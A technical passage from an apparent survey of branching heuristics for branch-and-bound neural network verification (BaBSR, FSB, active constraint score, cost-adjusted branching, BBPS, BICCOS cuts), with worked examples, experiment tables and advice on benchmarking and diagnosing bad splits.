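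A learned rule could still be useful for shortlisting neurons. Davis and colleagues suggest using one to select the candidates for lookahead, and it could do the same for FSB. The verifier would then compute real child bounds for the GNN's top few neurons and split the one with the best bounds. This would catch some bad predictions before they affected the tree, whereas Lu and Kumar's fall-back rule acts only after a proposed split has turned out badly. Exact ranking would also matter less, because the GNN would only have to place one good neuron in the shortlist.

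## Fitting the score to the bounding method and the cost of each split

Changing the bounding method can make a score less accurate, whether the score was learned or designed by hand. BaBSR estimates how much a split would improve the bound in a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately. A tighter relaxation already removes some of the error that BaBSR counts, so a split gains nothing from removing that part. The bounding method also determines how long each split takes, which none of the scores so far include.

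### When the relaxation links neurons

A triangle constrains one neuron at a time. A multi-neuron constraint is a linear inequality over the pre-activations and outputs of several ReLUs in a layer, and it excludes combinations of outputs that separate triangles would allow. Ferrari and colleagues add such constraints to branch and bound in the verifier MN-BaB.

A small network shows how this can change the best split. Let V and W both be ReLU(x1), let S be ReLU(x2 + x3), and let

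f = 2.2 + x2 − x3 + 2V − 2W − 0.5S,

with every input between −1 and 1. V and W cancel, and the true minimum is 0.2. Separate triangles lose 1.0 on V and W and 0.5 on S, so the root bound is −1.3. Adding the constraint W ≤ V restores the cancellation and raises the bound to −0.3, which leaves only the error from S. The table assumes that the verifier recomputes intermediate bounds after a split.

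| Neuron | BaBSR score | Gain in each child, triangles only | Gain in each child, with W ≤ V |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| W | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

BaBSR picks W, which is a good choice with triangle relaxations alone. With the constraint, splitting W leaves both children with a bound of −0.3, and each still needs a split on S. The tree then has seven nodes, while starting with S would give three.

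FSB computes child bounds for its shortlist, but Ferrari and colleagues point out that it too ignores multi-neuron constraints. Its bounds are therefore only estimates of those MN-BaB would compute.

### The active constraint score

MN-BaB writes each multi-neuron constraint as g ≤ 0, where g is a weighted sum of outputs and pre-activations minus a constant. During the backward pass, it adds γ·g to the linear lower bound on f, with a Lagrange multiplier γ ≥ 0. The bound remains valid because g is never positive for an actual network input. The verifier adjusts γ by gradient ascent to make the bound as high as possible.

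In the example, g is W − V. Adding γ(W − V) changes the coefficient of V from 2 to 2 − γ and the coefficient of W from −2 to γ − 2. At γ = 2, both coefficients are zero, so the two triangles no longer loosen the bound.

A positive multiplier after optimization means that the constraint is active: the bound depends on it. Ferrari and colleagues use this to define the active constraint score (ACS). For neuron j, it is

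score(j) = |Σ γₖPₖⱼ| + |Σ γₖQₖⱼ|,

where the sums run over the constraints k in the neuron's layer, Pₖⱼ is the weight of constraint k on the neuron's output, and Qₖⱼ is its weight on the pre-activation. The verifier has all these numbers once it has bounded the subproblem, so the score needs some multiplications but no extra backward pass.

The idea is that splitting a high-scoring neuron makes it exact and so tightens every constraint that depends on it. But a multiplier can be large even when no error remains, because it measures only how much the bound would fall if the constraint were looser. In the example, V and W each score 2 and S scores 0, so ACS also picks a useless split. This case is extreme because W ≤ V describes the two neurons perfectly. Constraints in a real network are usually approximate, so splitting their neurons may still remove some error.

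One possible fix is to apply BaBSR's backup score to the coefficients after the multipliers have changed them. V and W would then score 0 and S would score 0.5, which gives the right choice.

### Dividing the gain by the work

After splitting a neuron in layer k, MN-BaB recomputes the intermediate bounds in all later layers, so an early split takes more work than a late one. Cost adjusted branching (CAB) divides a neuron's score by an estimate of this work, and can do so with any score. For a network whose last layer is L, the estimate is

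cost(k) = Σ 2·dᵢ·Cᵢ, summed over layers i = k + 1 to L,

where dᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i and Cᵢ is the number of operations in a backward pass from that layer to the input. The factor of 2 covers the lower and upper bounds.

Ferrari and colleagues compute Cᵢ by adding up the operations for each layer that the pass crosses. They count a fully connected layer as its number of weights, a ReLU layer as its neurons plus its multi-neuron constraints, and a convolutional layer as its neurons times the square of the kernel width. The convolutional count leaves out the number of input channels, which an implementer should include because the count is otherwise much too low.

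In a network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output, a backward pass takes 20,000 operations from layer 2, 30,000 from layer 3 and 30,100 from the output, counting only the weights. The next table compares a possible split in each hidden layer of this network. Its last two columns assume that the root bound is −1.0 and that the verifier can repeat the same kind of split, with the same gain, until the proof is complete.

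| Layer of split | Operations per child | Gain in each child | Gain per million operations | Children in full tree | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,060,200 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 2 | 20 million |
| 2 | 6,060,200 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 6 | 36 million |
| 3 | 60,200 | 0.1 | 1.66 | 2,046 | 123 million |

An ordinary score ranks the layer 1 split first because its gain is ten times that of the layer 3 split. CAB ranks the layer 3 split first because it takes 1/167 as much work.

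When the bound has to rise by 1.0, CAB's choice is the worst of the three. The number of children doubles with every extra level, so splits that each raise the bound only a little can require far more work in total than they save individually. If the bound only had to rise by 0.1, one split in any layer would be enough, and the layer 3 split would take about 120,000 operations instead of 20 million. Dividing the score by the compute each split takes therefore makes most sense when a subproblem is nearly closed.

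Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that the total computation for a split includes the work on all later splits. They count only the immediate computation, which they report is a good proxy for the total.

### The MN-BaB experiments

Ferrari and colleagues tested each part of the verifier on two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, which have the same architecture and 10,340 ReLUs each. ResNet6-B was trained with stronger regularization, which makes a network easier to verify. They ran the verifier on 100 images per network, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 600 seconds per image. At most 75 images were provable on ResNet6-A and 71 on ResNet6-B, because the network misclassified the others or an attack found a counterexample.

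| Branching rule | Multi-neuron constraints | ResNet6-A proved | Mean time | ResNet6-B proved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 30% | 0.4 s | 58% | 0.7 s |
| None | Yes | 39% | 13.2 s | 61% | 4.1 s |
| BaBSR | No | 42% | 247.1 s | 61% | 78.3 s |
| BaBSR with CAB | No | 46% | 219.3 s | 63% | 64.9 s |
| FSB | Yes | 45% | 239.7 s | 64% | 67.0 s |
| BaBSR | Yes | 47% | 212.8 s | 63% | 65.5 s |
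| BaBSR with CAB | Yes | 48% | 202.7 s | 65% | 51.1 s |
| ACS | Yes | 51% | 186.4 s | 65% | 52.0 s |
| ACS with CAB | Yes | 55% | 170.7 s | 67% | 37.8 s |

With multi-neuron constraints, ACS proved four more images than BaBSR on ResNet6-A and two more on ResNet6-B. Adding CAB to ACS proved another four on ResNet6-A and another two on ResNet6-B. FSB proved two fewer images than BaBSR on ResNet6-A but one more on ResNet6-B. These differences are too small to show that FSB is worse than BaBSR in this verifier, but FSB clearly lost the large advantage it had on the OVAL networks.

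Ferrari and colleagues write that CAB works particularly well with ACS and multi-neuron constraints. The counts of verified images only partly support this. On ResNet6-A, CAB also helped BaBSR verify four more images without the constraints, but only one more with them. On ResNet6-B, CAB added two images in all three cases.

The trees shrank much more than it appears from the table. Multi-neuron constraints cut the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude, and using ACS instead of BaBSR cut it by another one to two. ACS needed fewer subproblems on about 75% of the properties on ResNet6-A and on all of them on ResNet6-B. These comparisons leave out properties that both versions proved without branching. They count the subproblems each version needed to reach the same lower bound, so they can include properties on which a version timed out.

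Mean time fell by only 12% and 21% when ACS replaced BaBSR, because timeouts dominate the mean. On ResNet6-A, BaBSR left 28 of the 75 provable images unproved and ACS left 24. If the verifier ran for 600 seconds on each unproved image, these images contribute 168 and 144 seconds to the two means. The four avoided timeouts then account for 24 of the 26 seconds saved. Even a 100-fold reduction in subproblems doesn't lower the mean if the property still times out.

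Similarly, adding CAB to ACS made every property faster to verify, with an average speedup of around 50%, but the mean time fell by only 8% on ResNet6-A and 27% on ResNet6-B.

ACS did less well on other networks. The next table compares it with BaBSR when both use multi-neuron constraints and CAB. Each row covers 1,000 images, except the ResNet8-A row, which covers 100.

| Network | ReLUs | BaBSR | ACS |
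|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | 71.0%, 21.3 s | 70.3%, 26.2 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 78.3%, 20.8 s | 77.2%, 46.2 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | 19.2%, 86.2 s | 17.6%, 90.9 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4,852 | 46.1%, 16.4 s | 45.8%, 18.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 49.4%, 49.5 s | 51.5%, 37.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet8-A | 11,364 | 19%, 390.7 s | 23%, 371.0 s |

BaBSR proved more than ACS on four of the six networks. Ferrari and colleagues suggest that ACS works best on larger networks, where more multi-neuron constraints are active and give the score more information. But size can't be the whole explanation, because BaBSR also did better on ConvSuper, the largest network in the table.

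### When every split costs the same

CAB helps only if the verifier recomputes intermediate bounds. *Beta-CROWN* keeps the bounds from the root, and Shi and colleagues do the same in their verifier, GenBaB, updating only the bounds of the neuron they split. Each split then requires only bounding f itself, which takes the same number of operations whichever layer the split is in, so CAB divides every score by the same number and the ranking doesn't change.

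*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that recomputing bounds after a split helps limit the growth of the tree. Recomputing them also takes memory, which CAB's operation count does not include. On ResNet6-B, MN-BaB processes 256 subproblems at once after a split in the last ReLU layer but only 4 after a split in the first, so a split in an early layer also uses the GPU less efficiently.

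*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) turns the constraint from each split into a linear constraint on the inputs, which can shrink the child subproblem's input region. It then tightens the bounds on selected "critical neurons". The time a split takes in such a verifier probably depends more on how many critical neurons the verifier selects than on the layer of the split.

### A score for verifiers that keep the root bounds

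GenBaB's score, called bound propagation with shortcuts (BBPS), assumes that a split leaves all other limits unchanged. For a ReLU, it estimates a child's bound as follows:

1. It takes the output coefficient a from the backward pass.
2. It replaces the neuron's relaxed line with the exact function for that child, which is zero in the inactive child and z in the active one.
3. It replaces z with a linear function of the inputs, which the verifier saved when it first computed l and u.
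4. It finds the minimum of the resulting linear function over the input region.

The third step is the shortcut because it skips the layers between the neuron and the input. BaBSR stops before this step and discards the linear part.

In the two-neuron network from the first section, carrying every neuron's linear term to the input gives estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 for A's children and 1.6 and −0.4 for B's. These match FSB's fast bounds and don't require a separate pass for each child. Shi and colleagues' formula shows the linear term of only the neuron being split, so it's unclear what happens to the other neurons' terms. Dropping those terms would give 2.85 and 0.85 for A's children and 2.6 and −0.4 for B's. Under either reading, comparing each split's worse child selects A.

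For a verifier that keeps the root bounds, BBPS also makes the right choice in the network where splitting P = ReLU(x1) could settle both Q and R. It estimates that P's inactive child stays at −3.5, so it selects Q or R instead.

The shortcut has two drawbacks. The saved functions take up memory. For a network with 3,172 ReLUs and 3,072 inputs, storing a lower and an upper function for every ReLU takes about 19 million numbers. The functions are also computed at the root, so they don't reflect earlier splits on the same path, and the estimates may get worse deeper in the tree.

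For ReLUs, BBPS has shown only a small improvement over BaBSR. On the ReLU network that Shi and colleagues used to test the backup score, BBPS proved 46.0% of the properties, 0.4 percentage points more than BaBSR. Adding the backup score to both removed the difference.

BBPS did better than FSB on a network for managing electric power, whose properties also involve sines, sigmoids and products. When the verifier split only ReLUs, it proved 21 of the 22 provable properties with BBPS and 18 with FSB. On four vision transformers, it proved the same number of properties with either heuristic. The power network result suggests that keeping the linear part may matter more when other nonlinear functions are present, but the difference is only three properties on one benchmark.

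### Branching with cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that excludes some relaxed solutions but no real ones. GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from an integer programming solver and uses them in fast bound computations. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024), gets its cuts from the search tree.

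Suppose that a subproblem with neurons A and B both inactive closes. No counterexample can then have both neurons inactive. If tA and tB are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this gives the cut

tA + tB ≥ 1.

The relaxation allows fractional values, so the cut also excludes solutions such as tA = tB = 0.4.

This cut doesn't help elsewhere in the same tree, because every other subproblem already has A or B active. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten it by dropping splits that raised the bound least along the path and have zero multipliers, then checking whether the subproblem still closes. If B being inactive is enough alone, the cut becomes tB = 1. The verifier can then fix B in the active phase everywhere, including in branches that never split it.

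When subproblems share cuts, the search order matters even for a true property, because closing one subproblem can help close another. BICCOS explores shallow subproblems first, since closing them gives cuts with fewer neurons. A split may therefore be good if it closes one child early and produces a cut with few neurons, even if the other child barely improves.

BICCOS can also try several branching choices before it commits to one. In the experiments, this multi-tree search ran for five rounds. Each round took the 50 most promising subproblems and created 400 children, equivalent to trying four different splits on each subproblem. All the trees share their cuts, and the verifier then continues with the tree it has expanded most often.

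With multi-tree search added, basic BICCOS proved more properties on two of the ten benchmarks, fewer on four and the same number on the other four. On the CNN-B-Adv network, the share of properties proved rose from 52.0% to 52.5%. The search took about 2 to 10 seconds per problem. Zhou and colleagues report that it significantly improves performance and cite a rise to 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv, but the version that reached 54.5% can also use cuts from an integer programming solver.

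The cuts themselves had a clearer effect. The table gives the mean number of subproblems on problems that needed branching, with the overall percentage of properties proved in brackets.

| Benchmark | No cuts | GCP-CROWN with solver cuts | Basic BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 (45.5%) | 28,559 (48.5%) | 18,614 (47.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 (47.5%) | 17,310 (49.0%) | 9,804 (52.0%) |
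| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 (51.0%) | 18,271 (54.5%) | 26,609 (55.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 1,886 (59.5%) | 1,884 (59.5%) | 1,465 (62.5%) |

Basic BICCOS reduced the mean number of subproblems by 71% on CNN-A-Adv and 46% on CNN-B-Adv, but on CNN-A-Mix-4 the mean was 17 times as high. That increase may not come from larger individual trees. BICCOS proved more properties on CNN-A-Mix-4, and if each mean covers only the problems that version solved, the additional hard problems would raise it. The first two columns are almost identical for CIFAR-100 because the integer programming solver produced no cuts.

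Zhou and colleagues used FSB in all these experiments, so the results don't show whether another branching rule would work better with cuts. The MN-BaB results give a reason to test this, because cuts, like multi-neuron constraints, remove errors that BaBSR may still count. BICCOS already records how much each split raised the bound when it decides which neurons to drop from a cut. A verifier could average these records for each neuron and use the averages to choose later splits, as integer programming solvers do with pseudo-costs. The averages would reflect the gains the verifier actually gets, because they would come from bounds that include the cuts.

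## Measuring a heuristic and finding out why it fails

Many of the experiments so far changed several parts of a verifier at once, and some used test problems that favored one rule. Anyone choosing a rule for their own networks will learn more from a controlled comparison, and can use the logs from the same runs to find out why a rule does badly.

### Comparing two rules

1. Choose the test problems before running either rule, and set aside those that an attack or the first bound settles.
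2. Keep everything except the rule the same: the bounding method and its number of iterations, the batch size, the policy for intermediate bounds, any cuts, and the load on the machine.
3. Record the number of nodes, the bounding time and the decision time for every run.
4. Run a random rule on the same problems, with several seeds.
5. Report true and false properties separately, because luck affects how soon a verifier finds a counterexample.

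The second step matters because the bounding method can change the number of subproblems far more than the rule does. De Palma and colleagues ran BaBSR with three bounding methods on the Base network. The mean number of subproblems was 7,014 with Gurobi's linear programs, 166,478 with their Proximal solver and 725,628 with single backward passes. Gurobi's count is low partly because it processed far fewer subproblems before the time limit. It timed out on 25% of the properties, compared with 20% for Proximal.

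The policy for intermediate bounds has a similar effect. In the next table, the rule is always FSB, and only this policy changes.

| Network | Recomputed after every split | Computed only at the root |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 56,824 subproblems, 385 s | 97,219 subproblems, 329 s |
| Wide | 15,750 subproblems, 248 s | 43,953 subproblems, 230 s |
| Deep | 490 subproblems, 18 s | 534 subproblems, 11 s |

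On Wide, keeping the root bounds nearly tripled the number of subproblems but still cut the running time by 7%. If two papers have different policies on keeping the root bounds, you can learn little about their branching rules by comparing their subproblem counts.

Some verifiers also adjust the bounding during the search. BaDNB, the full verifier of De Palma and colleagues, runs more iterations per subproblem when splits stop raising the bound. A weak branching rule would trigger this sooner and get tighter bounds, which would hide part of its weakness, so it's best to turn such features off when comparing rules.

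Batch size can also affect the measurements. BaDNB splits the open subproblems with the lowest bounds in batches of 100 to 1,600, depending on the experiment. Batching usually changes the time per node but not the tree when the property is true, but when it is false, a large batch may include many splits that the verifier didn't need.

The random rule shows how much of an improvement comes from splitting at all. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's tests of Venus2, random splits already gave most of the improvement over the original Venus. But drawing uniformly from all unstable neurons favors the layers that have more of them. The first layer of the Base network has 2,048 of its 3,172 ReLUs, so about 65% of the draws would fall there if the same fraction of ReLUs were unstable in every layer. A second random rule that draws a layer first and then a neuron within it would show whether a heuristic does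 more than pick a good layer.

### When a slower decision is worth making

The running time of a search is roughly

time = nodes × (bounding time + decision time),

where both times are averages per node. Only nodes that split need a decision, and in a finished binary tree these are just under half of all nodes. A decision that takes 20 milliseconds therefore adds about 10 milliseconds per node.

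Suppose a verifier spends time t on each node with its current rule, and a better rule adds time e per node. The better rule saves time if it removes more than a fraction e/(t + e) of the nodes. The table applies this to the GNN of Lu and Kumar, using their measurements for linear programs and those of De Palma and colleagues for a graphics processor (GPU).

| Setting | Current time per node | Added time per node | Nodes the GNN must remove |
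|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, Base | 1.1 s | 0.01 s | 0.9% |
| Linear programs, Deep | 9.6 s | 0.04 s | 0.4% |
| GPU, one decision at a time, Base | 5.6 ms | 10 ms | 64% |
| GPU, decisions in batches, Base | 5.6 ms | 1.2 ms | 18% |

When bounds are computed with linear programs, a GNN that takes 0.02 seconds per decision saves time overall with almost any improvement in the splits. With fast bounds, the same GNN would need to remove nearly two thirds of the nodes to save time if it handled subproblems one by one. In the OVAL experiment, it handled them in batches and saved time by removing 37% of the nodes.

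Testing k candidates takes k times as many child bounds as an ordinary split, so strong branching breaks even only if it makes the tree k times smaller. For a typical subproblem of the Base network, that is 1,300 times smaller. Speeding up all the bounds equally doesn't change this break-even point, but a verifier can lower it by testing candidates with a faster method than it uses for the final bounds, as FSB does.

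It's also important to measure the bounding time under each rule instead of reusing the baseline's figure, because bounding time depends on which layers the rule splits and how well the tree fills the GPU's batches.

### Test problems chosen with one of the rules

Lu and Kumar used BaBSR to find their properties. For each image, they picked a wrong label at random and did a binary search over ε, running BaBSR with a one-hour limit at each value. They kept only values at which the property was true or BaBSR timed out. They sorted the Base properties by BaBSR's solving time into 467 easy, 773 medium and 426 hard.

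Lu and Kumar warn that BaBSR's timeout rates on the easy and medium groups aren't comparable with those of other methods. They consider the rest of the numbers fair, but the mean times suggest that the problem extends beyond those timeout rates.

| Group | BaBSR's time, by selection | BaBSR, mean time | MIPplanet, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | under 800 s | 545 s | 1,499 s |
| Medium | 800 to 2,400 s | 1,370 s | 2,241 s |
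| Hard | over 2,400 s | 3,128 s | 2,251 s |

BaBSR has a lower mean time than MIPplanet on easy and medium properties and a higher one on hard properties. But Lu and Kumar put a property in the hard group only if BaBSR took more than 2,400 seconds on it, so BaBSR's mean for that group couldn't have been below 2,400 seconds. MIPplanet's mean hardly changes between the medium and hard groups, so the hard properties seem to be difficult for BaBSR more than difficult in general.

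On the harder groups, the same selection favors any rule whose mistakes differ from BaBSR's, which may explain part of the GNN's larger reductions in branches there. The easy group is more reliable evidence for the GNN, because the selection favored BaBSR there and the GNN still halved the number of branches.

De Palma and colleagues, who drew the OVAL set from this collection, consider the selection a strength because it leaves out properties that every method solves easily or that hardly any method can solve. This makes differences between rules easier to see, but it also means that comparisons with BaBSR on OVAL need confirmation on other problems.

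Newer benchmarks have a similar bias, toward or against a different verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 robustness properties that the set's proposer sorted by the running time of α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration. α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds on 18 of them. A new rule tested inside α,β-CROWN on this set therefore has the same advantage that BaBSR's rivals have on Lu and Kumar's hard group.

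A simple way to avoid this is to fix a few values of ε in advance and keep every property that needs branching. If that leaves too few properties of useful difficulty, one can run the search once with each rule and report the two sets separately.

### Problems that never reach a split

The 2026 competition included a verifier that doesn't branch. SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if both fail. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU and still settled 1,551 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

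SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Branching therefore matters mainly for true properties, and combining counterexamples and proofs into one total makes any difference between branching rules look smaller.

The share of easy problems also varies by benchmark. On cora_2024, a set of image classification problems, SuperSimple settled 147 problems and α,β-CROWN settled 152, so a branching rule could show little advantage there. The cifar100_2024 benchmark excludes every property that plain CROWN could prove. On it, SuperSimple found all 33 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found but proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

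In the α,β-CROWN tests of Davis and colleagues, FSB solved 617 problems, but only 411 were true properties that needed branching. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, only 19 of the 59 solved problems were of this kind, so more than two thirds were no use for judging the branching rule.

On easy problems, a verifier can also take longer to start than to search. Ladner and colleagues measured startup times from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, with 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. The competition extends each tool's time limit to allow for startup, and comparisons of running times outside the competition should subtract the startup time.

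### Averages that mislead

The mean time per solved problem can rise when a heuristic improves. Adding lookahead to pseudo-impact in Marabou raised the number of solved NN4Sys problems from 82 to 94, but it also raised the mean time from 150 seconds to 238. If the original 82 took as long as before, the 12 new ones averaged about 840 seconds. On the NAP benchmark, pseudo-impact had a much lower mean than BaBSR, 0.5 seconds compared with 29, even though it solved only 19 problems and BaBSR solved 30.

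Counting each timeout as the full time limit avoids this problem, but the limit then determines much of the mean. De Palma and colleagues' comparison on a larger CIFAR-10 network is an extreme case. They took results for the verifier VeriNet from a competition with a five-minute limit, but counted each of its timeouts as an hour to match their own runs. Those timeouts account for about 834 seconds of VeriNet's 846-second mean. They disclose this and mark the five-minute point on their plot of problems solved against time, which allows a fairer comparison.

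The measured speedup also depends on the type of mean. On Lu and Kumar's hard properties, the GNN is 2.0 times as fast as BaBSR by the ordinary mean and 3.1 times as fast by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the longest runs. The ordinary mean matters more to a user with a fixed amount of computing time, since it reflects the total time.

A comparison of two rules avoids most of these traps if it reports how many problems each rule solved, the mean time and node count on the problems both solved, and, for the rest, the lower bound each rule had reached after the same number of nodes. A plot of problems solved against time also shows how the results depend on the time limit.

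Many papers, including Davis and colleagues', don't report node counts, and counts from different kinds of verifier aren't comparable. On properties of the Wide network that all timed out, Gurobi's internal count ranged from 1 to 7,479, probably because Gurobi spends varying amounts of time on cuts before branching. Lu and Kumar left these counts out of their main comparison for that reason.

Running times can also change with the load on the machine. Lu and Kumar limited Gurobi to one thread per property, but on a 20-core machine it took much less time per property with about four properties running in parallel than with 16. They ran every method with 16 in parallel to keep the comparison fair.

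### Finding the cause of bad splits

To diagnose a rule, the verifier should log each split's layer, score, predicted gains and real gains. It already computes the real gains, so logging adds almost no time.

Lu and Kumar's relative improvement m is a useful summary. With a threshold of 0.2 for m, their fall-back rule used BaBSR's choice for 6.6% of splits on average on the Base network, but for 65% on the worst property. An average can therefore hide a few properties on which the rule fails most of the time.

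| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All scores are near zero | The score omits the neurons causing the error, or the error is spread over many neurons | Use the backup score, then test a few neurons from each layer with real child bounds |
| Predicted gains are far from real gains | The estimate leaves out the linear part, the split's constraint or the effect of a tighter relaxation | Center the inputs, and test a shortlist with the bounding method that the verifier actually uses |
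| One child never improves | The neuron's relaxation was already exact at the relaxed minimum, or the verifier keeps old intermediate bounds | Rank by the smaller real gain, or recompute intermediate bounds after the split |
| Splits repeatedly fall in one layer | Scores have different scales in different layers, or the layer has many correlated neurons | Shortlist neurons from every layer, and recompute the bounds within the layer |
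| Good early splits, then a stall | The remaining errors are small, or bounds from the root have become too loose | Spend more time on bounding, or pass the subproblem to an integer programming solver |
| A child's bound is below its parent's | A fast bounding method changed the slope of a lower line | Keep the parent's bound, which is also valid for the child |

Several of these symptoms have two possible causes, and a short test can usually separate them.

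When all scores are near zero at the root, the verifier can compute each neuron's contribution to the gap between the lower bound and the real output at the spurious counterexample x*. If a few neurons contribute most of the gap, the score fails to rank them highly, perhaps because it ignores positive coefficients. If a thousand neurons each contribute 0.001, no single split will help much, and a tighter relaxation is better.

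When one child's bound never improves, recomputing the intermediate bounds for that child alone will show why. Recomputing them raises the bound in the network where splitting P settles Q and R, but not for the active child of B in the two-neuron network, because B was the wrong neuron to split.

Inaccurate predictions are harder to diagnose because the log contains real gains only for the neurons that the verifier split. Lu and Kumar's method for collecting training data can provide gains for other neurons. They ran a fast heuristic for a random number of splits, from 0 to 10, and then computed real child bounds for a sample of neurons. The sample combined neurons with high BaBSR scores and random ones covering at least 5% of each layer. Diagnosis would benefit from going deeper than 10 splits, since BaBSR may become less accurate late in a search.

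Repeated splits in one layer can be the right choice, so before changing the rule, an implementer should check whether the real gains per second in that layer are lower than in other layers.

For a stall, BaDNB has an automatic remedy. It keeps a moving average of how much the bound rises from parent to child and compares this with what more iterations would achieve. It switches to the next, slower bounding setting when

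average gain per split < extra tightness × (current time per bound / new time per bound).

For example, if the slower setting takes twice as long and raises the bound by 0.1, BaDNB switches once the average gain falls below 0.05. On the Wide network, this rule reduced the mean number of subproblems from 43,953 to 11,259 and the mean time from 230 seconds to 166. On Base and Deep, it reduced the time by only 6% and 8%.

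### Rules and settings in current verifiers

The annual competition is the best public record of which verifiers perform well, but its reports contain little about their branching rules. Ladner and colleagues print each team's description of its tool, and none of these descriptions names a default rule for splitting ReLUs. The scores also compare whole systems, whose parameters the participants chose before the organizers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table therefore combines the competition reports with papers and documentation.

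| Verifier | What it splits and how it chooses | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | ReLUs, by kFSB with three candidates | Rule, number of candidates, minimum or maximum of the child bounds, batch size, iterations |
| Marabou | ReLUs, with pseudo-impact as the strongest built-in rule according to Davis and colleagues | BaBSR and polarity are also available |
| NeuralSAT | ReLU phases, within a search that learns from conflicts; rule not named | Its authors say that it needs no tuning |
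| PyRAT | Inputs on small networks, with a heuristic called ReCIPH; ReLUs on larger ones, rule not named | Verification mode and type of relaxation, chosen for each benchmark |
| CORA | Inputs and neurons at the same time; rule not named | None described for branching |
| Bright | Branch and bound on ReLU networks; rule not named | Custom branching rules, and conditions for passing subproblems to an integer programming solver |

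Marabou didn't enter the competition in 2025 or 2026, so its rules have no recent results there. Its default rule may not be its strongest, so anyone who uses Marabou as a baseline should set the rule explicitly and report it. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, is still under development but may be a convenient place to test a new rule because its developers designed it for that purpose.

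The documentation of ModelVerification.jl, a verifier from the Intelligent Control Lab, also lists a function that computes scores for kFSB, the rule from α,β-CROWN.

Users of α,β-CROWN often start from a configuration file written for a similar benchmark, and these files can differ greatly from the defaults. For example, zhouxingshi's published GenBaB configuration for the electric power benchmark uses 200 branching candidates, a batch size of 64 and 50 iterations for each child's bound. If the verifier tests both children of every candidate with one backward pass each, choosing a split takes 400 passes, while bounding the two chosen children takes about 100. By the running-time model above, this shortlist would have to remove 80% of the nodes to save time over a rule that chooses splits in almost no time. A shortlist this long may be reasonable for a network with sines and products, where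 quickly computed scores are less reliable, but on an ordinary ReLU classifier the number of candidates is the first setting to reduce.
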